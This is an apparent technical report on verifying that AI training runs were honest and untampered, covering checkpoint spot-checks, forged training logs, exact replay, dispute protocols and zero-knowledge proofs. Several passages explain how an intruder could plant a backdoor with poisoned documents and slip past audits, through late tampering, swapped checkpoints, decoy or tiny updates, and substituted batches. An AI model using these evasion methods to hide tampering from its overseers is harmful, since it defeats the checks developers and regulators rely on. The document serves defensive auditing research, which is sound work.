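If a chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*fT*). An average of one snapshot every ten days gives a 95% chance over a 30-day run. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million advanced chips. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

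The least certain part of the plan is whether a transcript can prove how a model was trained. In Jia and colleagues' ownership disputes, a thief gains nothing by forging a history if that takes more compute than training the model honestly. A government hiding a banned run might be willing to use twice the compute of the original training, and it would have the genuine transcript to work from. Shavit therefore treats the required proof as a harder, unsolved problem, which he calls proof-of-training-transcript. He suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they can't yet know what the weights will be at each snapshot. It isn't clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

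### Storing the checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model

Berghoff allowed at most 2 gigabytes per checkpoint for what was then a large network, with about 134 million weights. A model with a trillion parameters needs far more. A reasonable assumption is 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for a 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. So

10¹² parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes per checkpoint

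1,000 checkpoints × 14 terabytes = 14 petabytes

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all the checkpoints would cost $280,000 a month. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run can afford this. Security may be a bigger concern, since the later checkpoints are nearly finished models and therefore worth stealing.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, reduces the storage by keeping only some checkpoints and recomputing the others when a verifier needs them. If training is deterministic, a developer could hash all 1,000 checkpoints but keep only every tenth, which would take 1.4 petabytes. To check the segment that starts at checkpoint 417, someone would first rerun the training from checkpoint 410. This adds four or five segments to the average check, but the verifier can check those segments too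 by comparing the hash at the end of each.

SciCheck saves space by letting the verifier choose segments after every epoch. The scientist then keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in revealing a fixed number of choices gradually. A scientist who has seen the last choice would presumably know it was safe to cheat from then on. Deleting checkpoints is also a bad idea for a developer worried about intruders, because if it discovered a break-in six months later, it might no longer have the checkpoints from the week it happened.

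### How many segments to check

If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

The formula allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice, so it slightly understates the chance for a verifier who never does.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
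| 10% | 65% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| 0.1% (one in 1,000) | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total number of segments. If a developer falsified a tenth of the segments, 29 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $492 million and has 1,000 segments, those checks cost about $14 million. Saving ten times as many checkpoints makes each segment shorter and cuts the cost to $1.4 million with the same chance of detection, but storing all the checkpoints would take 140 petabytes.

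In a less encouraging example from Berghoff, a verifier who checks 50 of 2,500 segments has a 90% chance of missing all five false ones. He adds that an attacker could also lie about how many steps a segment contained, listing a normal number when it really had many more, with a large amount of poisoned data. The verifier would discover this only by rerunning that segment.

### A lying trainer and a compromised one

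Proof-of-learning assumes that the trainer may be lying, usually to avoid the cost of training. A trainer who wants to save a lot of money has to fake much of the run. If half the segments are false, checking five segments will expose the lie 97% of the time.

SolarWinds was an honest company, but its build server was compromised. In the equivalent attack on training, the developer pays for the whole run and wants to know if anything went wrong. The intruder isn't trying to save computation and has no reason to alter more steps than the attack needs.

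In some ways, an honest developer is easier to help. It can give its own security team the data and weights, so it doesn't need encryption between the two sides or a neutral cluster. It can also treat the training cluster as the prover and a separately secured team as the verifier. Jia and colleagues considered a similar case, in which they wanted to catch hired machines that returned wrong results because of a fault or an attack.

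However, the intruder may control the program that writes the log. Suppose a program like SUNSPOT replaces a data file for 20 steps and then restores the original. If the log lists the hashes of the original documents, a rerun on those documents won't reproduce the next checkpoint. If it lists the hashes of the poisoned documents, the verifier can see without a rerun that they aren't in the approved dataset. The verifier can find the tampering in both cases if it checks the affected segment, but it needs its own clean copies of the data and code. If the poison was already in the approved dataset, the rerun will train on it too, as a parallel run would.

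Shavit's random snapshots could also help. They come from the chip's built-in software, not the training program, so an intruder who controlled only the training job could not easily falsify them or know when the next one was due.

### Tampering that lasts a few steps

If the 20 poisoned steps all fall in one of 1,000 segments, ten random checks would find them only 1% of the time. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rerun 950 different segments, which takes almost as much compute as repeating the whole run. Shorter segments don't help, because the chance of catching a single brief change equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats.

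This is a major disadvantage compared with a full parallel run, where comparing the final weights would almost certainly reveal the change. In segment recomputation, all the later segments follow correctly from the backdoored weights, so they will pass, and only the one false segment can fail.

An intruder who spreads poisoned documents across many segments is easier to catch. If 250 documents each go into a different segment, a quarter of the segments are false, and ten checks will find at least one of them 94% of the time. An intruder who knows about the checks would therefore put all the documents into one segment.

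A verifier might do better by checking the segments with unusually large updates, as Jia and colleagues do. They tested this on a forged history that joined a short, genuine training run to a stolen model. The jump between the two was much larger than any real update, so checking only the largest update in each epoch found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found it only once in 390 attempts.

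A few hundred poisoned documents would be much harder to spot than such a jump. If a model trains on 30 trillion tokens in 1,000 segments, each segment covers 30 billion tokens. Adding 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would change less than 0.001% of one segment, so the distance between its two checkpoints would probably look normal. Statistics from individual steps might reveal more, but SciCheck used them and missed much cruder tampering. Berghoff also warns that an attacker could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to make a large change look like several ordinary ones, though this would at least create more false segments for random checks to find.

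The size of an update also depends on the stage of training. Jia and colleagues check the largest updates within each epoch, which spreads the checks over the run. A language model trained on a single pass through its data has only one epoch, so the verifier would have to divide the run into artificial periods. Otherwise, most of the checks might fall in the part of the run where the step size was largest.

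It may be better to choose which segments to check using what is known about the attack. The German-language backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted weakened with further training, so an intruder has a reason to tamper late. If one of the last 50 of 1,000 segments were altered, 29 random checks among those 50 would have a 58% chance of finding it, compared with about 3% for 29 checks across the whole run. An intruder could avoid these checks by tampering earlier, but the backdoor might then fade before release. An honest developer could also check any segment that coincided with an unexplained login, restart or slowdown.

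### Swapped checkpoints

To find a swapped checkpoint like Heron's, the verifier only has to compare two hashes, one from when the run saved the checkpoint and one from when it loaded it. This doesn't require luck or recomputation, and a computer can compare 1,000 such pairs almost instantly.

The original transcript format stores each checkpoint only once, as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. If the stored copy is the genuine file, the segment after it will fail if the verifier reruns it, and if it is the intruder's file, the segment before it will fail. Either way, the swap produces one false segment in 1,000, which the verifier will probably miss. Logging the second hash avoids this.

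Liu and Sharma apply the same check at every step. Their recorder makes a fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a much narrower fixed matrix and hashing the result, which is faster than hashing all the weights. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, and a separate hash of the optimizer state has to match in the same way. Liu and Sharma prove that an edit almost certainly changes the fingerprint unless it alters many weights. An intruder who changes the weights in memory between two steps would therefore leave a mismatch in the log, even if every saved checkpoint matched. The log would still match if the intruder changed the data or the calculation during a step, so the verifier has to rerun that step to find the change.

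## Can a false training history pass the check?

Unless training is deterministic, a verifier who reruns a segment has to accept small differences from the logged checkpoint, which a forger can exploit. Researchers have forged training logs that passed the original proof-of-learning check, using a small fraction of the computation that training requires. Later fixes appear to stop the published forgeries but can still miss a small change to a few steps, which is what a developer should worry about most on its own cluster.

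### Why one tolerance doesn't suit a whole run

The original protocol uses a single tolerance for every segment, so that tolerance has to allow for the largest rounding differences in the run. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found that these differences are usually larger early in training than later, so a tolerance that lets the early segments pass is too loose for the later ones.

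Choosing a better tolerance is hard because nobody has a precise model of the rounding noise. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) prove that, for any chosen share of honest reruns, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. They don't know how to calculate it, because it depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights.

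### Forging a whole run

In this research, the forger is usually someone who has stolen a model's final weights and wants a training log that ends in them. Jia and colleagues count the forgery as successful if the log passes the check and took less computation to produce than honest training. Their experiments suggested that such a forgery was too hard, but they did not prove it.

Zhang and colleagues challenged the assumption that inventing checkpoints and training data that fit together takes a lot of computation. They made up a series of checkpoints, each very close to the next, and altered the training images, invisibly to the eye, until a training step on them hardly moved the weights. Rerunning the training from one checkpoint therefore gave a result within the tolerance of the next. The starting weights followed the required random distribution but were arranged to be as close as possible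 to the stolen model.

Each forged step cost as much as 31 honest ones, but the forged log could be much shorter. Honest training took 78,000 steps, so the forgery was cheaper if it had fewer than about 2,516. A faster version processed 100 steps together. In timed tests, it passed the check and beat honest training with these numbers of forged steps:

| Model and data | Forged steps |
|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
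| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18 on ten categories from ImageNet, a larger image collection | 500 to 18,000 |

The forgery works only if the verifier doesn't know the real dataset. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that share their data but train separate models. If one hospital claims the other's model as its own, the thief knows the training data but the verifier doesn't. The verifier could look for signs that one dataset is an altered copy of the other, but the forgery also worked when the thief used a separate half of CIFAR-10.

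Fang and colleagues, who include all seven researchers who proposed the original protocol, agreed that the protocol was insecure but disputed Zhang and colleagues' evidence. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had assumed a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between two independently trained models. When Fang and colleagues made the checkpoint interval and the tolerance each ten times smaller, the forgery stopped working. The verifier should choose these settings, so it could easily prevent the attack.

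They then found two cheaper forgeries that don't depend on those settings, and tested them on the same ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 classifiers.

- **Tiny updates.** The forged log claims a step size so small that the weights barely move. The claimed update and the verifier's rerun are both much smaller than the tolerance, so the difference between them is too. This passed even when the verifier reran every segment. Its cost was at most one forward pass (running the model without computing a gradient) per checkpoint. Honest training takes the equivalent of about three per step, or 300 for a checkpoint every 100 steps.
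- **Decoy updates.** This forgery attacks the assumption that the largest updates represent the whole run. The forger does a few genuine steps with very large updates and makes up the rest. A verifier who checks only the five largest updates per epoch will pick the genuine ones every time. If the verifier reruns 10% of the training, the forgery costs only a little over 10% of an honest run.

The original protocol from Jia and colleagues checks large updates to catch a short training run joined to a stolen model. This works against a forger who doesn't know which segments the verifier will choose, but the decoys let a forger arrange that choice.

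### What a sound check would need

Zhang and colleagues considered varying the tolerance over the run, but thought a forger could adapt by placing the later checkpoints closer together. Their stronger proposal was a cryptographic proof that the training program had run. They considered this secure but far too slow.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the update. If the logged update is *g* and the rerun gives *g*′, the verifier accepts the segment only if

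‖*g* − *g*′‖ < *α* × min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

With *α* = 1, the two updates must point within 60 degrees of each other. Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.008, the logged update has size 0.0001, and the rerun produces one of size 0.00001. The two differ by at most 0.00011, so the original check accepts the logged update. They also differ by at least 0.00009, which exceeds the new limit of 0.00001, so the new check rejects it.

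In tests, this rule rejected both the tiny updates and Zhang and colleagues' forgery. In all five runs, it accepted an honest model trained with a step size 100 times smaller than usual. The rule can't expose decoys if the verifier still reruns only the largest updates, because those are genuine. Rerunning randomly chosen updates would work better, since most of the log is false.

Even so, Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure. A proof would need a better model of the noise and a way to choose segments whose correctness guarantees that the rest are correct. It would also have to show that knowing the final weights doesn't let a thief find a genuine training path to them that takes little computation. Fang and colleagues tried to find such a path by reordering the data and by inventing new data. Both attempts failed, which is reassuring but doesn't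 rule out a cleverer method.

### Different data, nearly the same update

A log can also misstate the training data even when every checkpoint in it is real. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call two datasets *forgeable* if someone can take a log of training on either dataset, replace its examples with examples from the other, and still pass the check at every step.

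This is possible because a training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and averages over large batches tend to be similar. Let *σ*² measure how much the updates from single examples vary, and let *b* be the batch size. The chance that a batch's update differs from the overall average by *ε* or more is at most

*σ*² ÷ (*bε*²)

If *σ* is 1 and *ε* is 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. So two random batches will often produce updates within 2*ε* of each other, even if they share no examples.

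Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched for batches without it that gave nearly the same update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they could choose from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

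If such a substitution passes the check, a log can't prove that a developer didn't use a particular document. A company could train on a pirated novel, replace the batches that contained it, and present the altered log as evidence that it never used the book. It could also claim to have deleted someone's personal data from a model without changing the model.

Later measurements make this look less serious in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from existing forging methods with the noise in honest reruns. They tested several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in modern language models. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the noise. Even an error of 10⁻⁶ can reveal a forgery if honest reruns agree much more closely than that. A verifier who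 measures the noise first and sets the tolerance to match can catch these forgeries.

A perfect substitution is harder still. Suliman and colleagues show that there may be infinitely many batches with exactly the same gradient if examples can contain any numbers. They conjecture that finding one made of valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

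*zkUnlearner* (2025), a system of zero-knowledge proofs that a model has forgotten certain data, proposes defences against two published ways of forging training logs by substituting batches. *PoLO* (2025) avoids rerunning training. It divides the run into pieces and gives each checkpoint a watermark that depends on the previous piece. The verifier checks the watermark and the model's accuracy, so forgeries aimed at reruns no longer apply. But this is a poor substitute for rerunning as a check for tampering, because a model trained on a few poisoned documents could presumably still carry the right watermark and score well.

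### Fixing the data order and testing what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a more determined forger, such as a developer hiding banned training data from a regulator. This forger has the genuine log and may be willing to use more computation than the original run did.

Their first defence takes away the forger's choice of starting weights and data order. Before training, the developer hashes every example *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, adds a number *r* of its choice, and hashes the combined result:

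seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

The random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the training data and use it to check the start of the run, instead of testing whether the weights look random. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order. A forger therefore has to finalize the data before knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches each example, and so can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. Substituting a batch also changes the seed, so the rest of the log no longer matches.

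The second defence uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization of *d* = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorization of the data from each segment of training peaked at the checkpoint right after it and then faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the step size is small.

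A made-up checkpoint usually lacks this peak. When Choi and colleagues filled part of a log with weighted averages of two real checkpoints, the loss curve looked normal but the log failed the memorization test. When they joined two separate runs, memorization of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. The test could also reveal that a trainer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. A forger could briefly train each false checkpoint on the claimed data, but this would move the weights further and might show up as unusually large updates.

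The tests take little computation because the verifier can use 1% of the data. Each sampled example needs four loss calculations, and each calculation takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the tests take about 1.3% of the training computation (4 × 1% ÷ 3). Any segments the verifier reruns take additional computation.

| Forgery | What it exploits | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
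| Altered images between made-up checkpoints | A loose tolerance and unfamiliar data | More frequent checkpoints; a proportional tolerance; a seed based on the data |
| Tiny updates | A fixed tolerance | A proportional tolerance |
| Decoy updates | Checking only the largest updates | Random checks; memorization tests on every segment |
| Two runs joined together | Checking too few segments | Checking the largest updates; memorization tests |
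| Substituted batches | A tolerance wider than the honest noise | A tolerance based on measured noise; a seed based on the data |
| A few undeclared documents | The cost of rerunning everything | Rerunning the affected segment, if the verifier happens to choose it |

The memorization test can't find undeclared documents because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Large additions can still be detected in other ways. Adding 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more data from a different source (computer code), made its update noticeably larger, and a rerun confirmed the problem. But Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and could miss a backdoor planted by a small edit to the weights.

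### A developer checking its own cluster

Most of these forgeries are ways to fake a training run with little compute. An intruder on a developer's cluster doesn't need them, because the run there is real. A security team with its own copy of the data and settings would also notice altered training examples or an implausibly small step size.

The intruder instead has to fit a tampered result into an otherwise honest log. Forgeability is the most relevant result here, because Thudi and colleagues' forger also starts with a genuine log and needs to falsify only a few steps. An intruder who controls the logging program could train on a poisoned batch and record a clean one that gives a similar update. But if the seed fixes the data order, the verifier already knows which batch belongs at that step, and that batch is very unlikely to give the same update as the poisoned one.

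Choi and colleagues' method can also handle data that arrive in large instalments, by calculating a new seed for each one, but this protection doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

A loose tolerance would still be dangerous. An intruder could make an edit to a checkpoint small enough to pass even if the verifier reruns the segment where it was made. Small edits could also accumulate. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the distance the weights move in a typical segment, and an intruder pushes them by almost that much in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments. If later training doesn't undo the pushes, they add up to nearly ten segments' worth of movement. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving about a third of one segment's movement. The verifier could notice that the errors kept pointing the same way, but only by rerunning many segments and comparing their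 errors.

Outside verifiers may have to tolerate some differences in results because they lack the original hardware. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier with the original hardware and software could demand an exact match, as other researchers had proposed. A developer checking its own cluster usually has both, so it should train deterministically and investigate any difference.

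## Can training be verified exactly, or without rerunning it?

Many outside verifiers lack the original hardware and aren't allowed to see the data or the weights. To get around this, researchers have tried making training produce the same bits on almost any computer, letting two trainers who disagree narrow the dispute to one small calculation, and having the trainer prove mathematically that the training was correct. Exact replay now works for a small, fully open model, but it takes several times as much compute as normal training. Dispute protocols leave the referee very little to compute, but someone still has to repeat the whole run. Mathematical proofs reveal the least, but they are far too slow for a whole frontier run.

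### Replaying a run on different hardware

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on networks of other people's computers, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone check any step. According to *OPEN-1B*, the run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 H100s. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash for each step that covers the batch, gradients, weights and optimizer state. A volunteer can rerun a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

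Gensyn's library, RepOps, removes the differences between chips one by one:

- **Sums:** Every chip adds numbers in the same fixed order.
- **Multiplying and adding:** Some chips can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding instead of two. RepOps always rounds twice.
- **Very small numbers:** Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.
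- **Random numbers:** RepOps calculates each one from the seed and its position in the sequence, so it doesn't matter how many processors share the work.
- **Averages:** Processors and NVIDIA GPUs can round a division differently, so both multiply by the same precomputed fraction instead.

Most of the matrix multiplications used 8-bit integers and kept their totals as 32-bit integers. As with CertiSum's exact sums, the order of addition can't affect the result as long as the total fits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 of them, far more than the 16,384 tokens that each GPU processed at a time. But Gensyn chose integers mainly for speed, since the reproducible 16-bit version was about 1.6 times slower. Much of the remaining arithmetic used floating-point numbers and relied on the fixed order.

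One computer replays a step by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. For each machine, the replay program calculates the eight GPUs' gradients in order, adding each to a running total. It then combines the six totals in the same pairs as the cluster did and updates the weights.

Replaying training is slow. Eight H100s running Gensyn's software processed 42,100 tokens a second, so a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. A volunteer also has to start from a published checkpoint, so checking the last step before the next checkpoint means replaying 100 steps, which takes about 25 hours. Replaying the whole run would take one H100 about 2.4 years.

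Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different parts. All of the roughly 810 segments between checkpoints need checking, because an intruder can fit an attack into a single segment. If volunteers picked segments at random, they would need about 5,900 checks on average to cover them all, so assigning segments would be better. Some volunteers might also falsely claim to have checked a segment.

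The run stopped and restarted several times, and Gensyn compared hashes for the steps that the cluster repeated after each restart. But the paper doesn't report how many steps outsiders have replayed, and Rhyner and colleagues point out that it reports no replay on a different number of GPUs. The volunteers also rely on RepOps, which is proprietary. If someone had tampered with RepOps, the cluster and the volunteers could get the same wrong answer.

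Training with RepOps took 6.8 times as long as with optimized 16-bit PyTorch on one machine, and 5.2 times as long on six. The gap narrowed because the slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch proportionally more, so the slowdown on a frontier cluster with a fast network might be closer to 6.8 times. Neither figure includes hashing. With a hash at every step, training on six machines took 6.7 times as long as with PyTorch, processing 169,400 tokens a second compared with 1.136 million. Gensyn expects to remove most of the time spent hashing by doing it on the GPUs.

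At 5.2 times the usual cost, a run like Grok 4's would cost about $2.6 billion instead of $492 million. A developer with two identical clusters has no reason to pay that, since determinism on the same hardware can add as little as 2% to the cost. Anyone who needs to compare results from different chips would probably do better with a method like CertiSum, if it works in runs much longer than its 200-step tests.

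### Recording which way the numbers round

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer and the auditor can use different types of GPU. A client pays a company to train a model. If the client later becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the training and compares the results. The method is "optimistic" because the training is repeated only if the client asks for an audit.

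The trainer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. This removes most differences between GPUs, but some can remain when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If they were rounding to whole numbers, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor got 2.5001 and rounded it to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

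The auditor must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer got 1.9999 and the auditor got 2.0001, both would round to 2 on their own, but copying the trainer's "up" would give the auditor 3. The trainer therefore records "ignore" for results safely away from the halfway point.

The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million parameters) and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step.

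The log is the biggest obstacle to using this method on a large model. For GPT-2, it took up at least 18 megabytes per step, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At that rate, a run of 30 trillion tokens would produce about a million terabytes of logs, which would cost about $20 million a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month. A larger model would need even more storage. Almost all of the log is useless, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries an auditor will need.

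A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions to suit itself. If 20 numbers in a step were close enough to halfway, it could produce 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different versions of that step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings. They are probably right, since each choice changes one number by a tiny amount, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

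### Finding the first disputed step

If the two final hashes differ, the client knows that somebody is wrong but not who. A judge can find out by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run.

Suppose the run has one million steps, and both sides agree on the starting weights but disagree on the final ones. The judge asks each side for a hash of the weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the judge searches the second half of the run next. Otherwise, the judge searches the first half. Each round halves the number of steps left to search. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds narrow the search to one step. Both sides started that step with the same weights and finished it with different ones, so the judge can rerun it and see who is right. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the search ends at two neighbouring saved checkpoints, so the judge may have to rerun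 more than one step.

Halving requires very few messages, but it can require a lot of work from the two trainers. If they kept only the starting and final weights, they would have to rerun 500,000 steps for the first answer, up to 250,000 for the next, and so on, which could add up to almost a million steps. They could avoid this by hashing the weights and optimizer state at every step, but each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*. A million hashes would take one computer about 174 days.

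Verde, another Gensyn project, uses fewer rounds and more hashes. For the same million steps, it could work like this:

1. Both trainers save a checkpoint every 10,000 steps and send the referee all 100 hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs.
2. They rerun those 10,000 steps and send a hash for every 100. This narrows the dispute to 100 steps.
3. They rerun those 100 steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the step.

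Each trainer reruns only 10,100 steps, about 1% of the run.

The referee has to recalculate at most one operation within the step. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each trainer sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the trainers differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the agreed model design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier result that both accepted. If only the output differs, the referee recalculates that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

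The referee is certain to get the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but it will accept a wrong result if all of them are dishonest. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who use the same data centre might have related faults. Running two training jobs under one administrator account has the same weakness.

With two trainers, the client pays for two full runs, and each is slower because the results must match bit for bit across hardware. An early version of RepOps added 67% to the training time of a billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU, so the total would be at least 3.3 times the cost of one ordinary run. The slowdown appears much smaller than the one in *OPEN-1B*, but it was measured against 32-bit PyTorch, and developers normally train in faster, lower-precision formats. Verde's tests also used only one GPU at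 a time.

This protocol would work well for a developer doing a parallel run, because it could show which of the two clusters went wrong. Verde's referee could be a single isolated computer with its own copy of the approved data and code, which would be much easier to protect than a third cluster.

### Proving that training was correct without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check a training run without anyone repeating it. The prover first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the dataset and the weights without revealing them. It then proves that the committed weights result from applying a stated training method to the committed data. The verifier sees the method, the model's design, the commitments and the proof, but not the data or the weights.

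Take a matrix multiplication, where the prover claims that *C* = *AB*. The proof system turns each matrix into a polynomial that matches its entries and also has values in between them. The claim then becomes

*C̃*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *Ã*(*u*, *w*) × *B̃*(*w*, *v*)

where the sum runs over *w*, the position along a row of *A* and a column of *B*. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will differ for almost every choice of *u* and *v*, so the verifier can pick *u* and *v* at random and check only there.

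This still leaves a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* halves the number of terms in each round, using a new random number from the verifier, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Functions such as exponentials don't fit this method, so in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) the prover instead shows that each pair of inputs and outputs appears in a public table. These methods make checking quick, but the prover has to do much more work for every operation in every step.

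*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves the whole training process. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained in batches of 16 images, each step took 15 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the run had, because each new proof also covers the earlier ones. Srivastava and colleagues needed about six seconds per step to train and audit a similar classifier with the same batch size.

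Other systems are faster, but they prove different things or use different networks, and proving time depends on more than the number of parameters. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each step in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters.

Liao and colleagues tested their system on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The proof covers the model's calculations and the updates to those matrices. Such proofs look most useful for fine-tuning, given what an insider can do with it.

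*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid proving every training step by basing the proof on how close the finished model is to the best possible solution. This approach makes sense for simple models with a single best solution, but large language models don't have one.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished checkpoint performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on it. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't adjust them to suit the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds on 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

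Despite its name, this is a private test of a model, not a proof of training. A backdoored model would pass if the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues also run the proof on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so the full-precision model could behave differently. They consider proving every training step of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

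### How far each method is from a frontier run

| Method | Guarantee | Reported overhead | Largest test | What the verifier must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (*OPEN-1B*) | Every replayed step follows exactly from the declared data and code | 5.2 to 6.8 times, plus hashing and the replay | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | Data, code, settings and checkpoints |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | The auditor's run matches, or the judge can find where it differs | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, plus the log and the auditor's full run | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | The auditor needs the data, settings and rounding log |
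| Refereed dispute (Arun and colleagues) | The right result if one trainer is honest | Two full runs, each about 1.7 times as long on an A100 | A billion parameters for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning, on one GPU | The trainers need everything; the referee needs the data, the starting weights, hashes and one operation |
| Proof of training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | The committed weights follow from the committed data | 15 minutes per step | 10 million parameters | The model's design, commitments and the proof |
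| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model gets the claimed score | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | The model's design, a commitment, the test text and the proof |

Gensyn's run is by far the largest of the training tests, at about 4 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Grok 4's training took roughly 130,000 times as many. The only obvious barriers to exact replay at Grok 4's scale are the price and the engineering needed to divide a much larger model among thousands of GPUs.

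The gap is much wider for proofs of training. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs cost at least 10,000 times as much as the calculation being proved. Proving Grok 4's training run would cost about $4.9 trillion, and a proof system 100 times more efficient would still cost $49 billion.

### Which method suits whom

A developer has little use for zero-knowledge proofs internally because it has nothing to hide from its own security team. It should train deterministically, hash the training state often, and add a Verde-style search if it has the resources for a parallel run. Gensyn's step hashes are worth copying even without the rest of its system, because they let a verifier check any step exactly after replaying the steps since the last saved checkpoint.

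A regulator has a harder problem because the developer will want to keep its data and weights secret. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing companies audit each other, but their method works for a private model only if the developer trusts the auditor with the weights. Exact replay inside a neutral cluster, as Shavit proposed, is more realistic. Reproducibility across hardware would let the regulator choose chips it trusts instead of the developer's. Zero-knowledge proofs could support narrower claims, for example that a committed model scores below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities. The regulator would still need hardware attestation or some other evidence that the developer is running that model.

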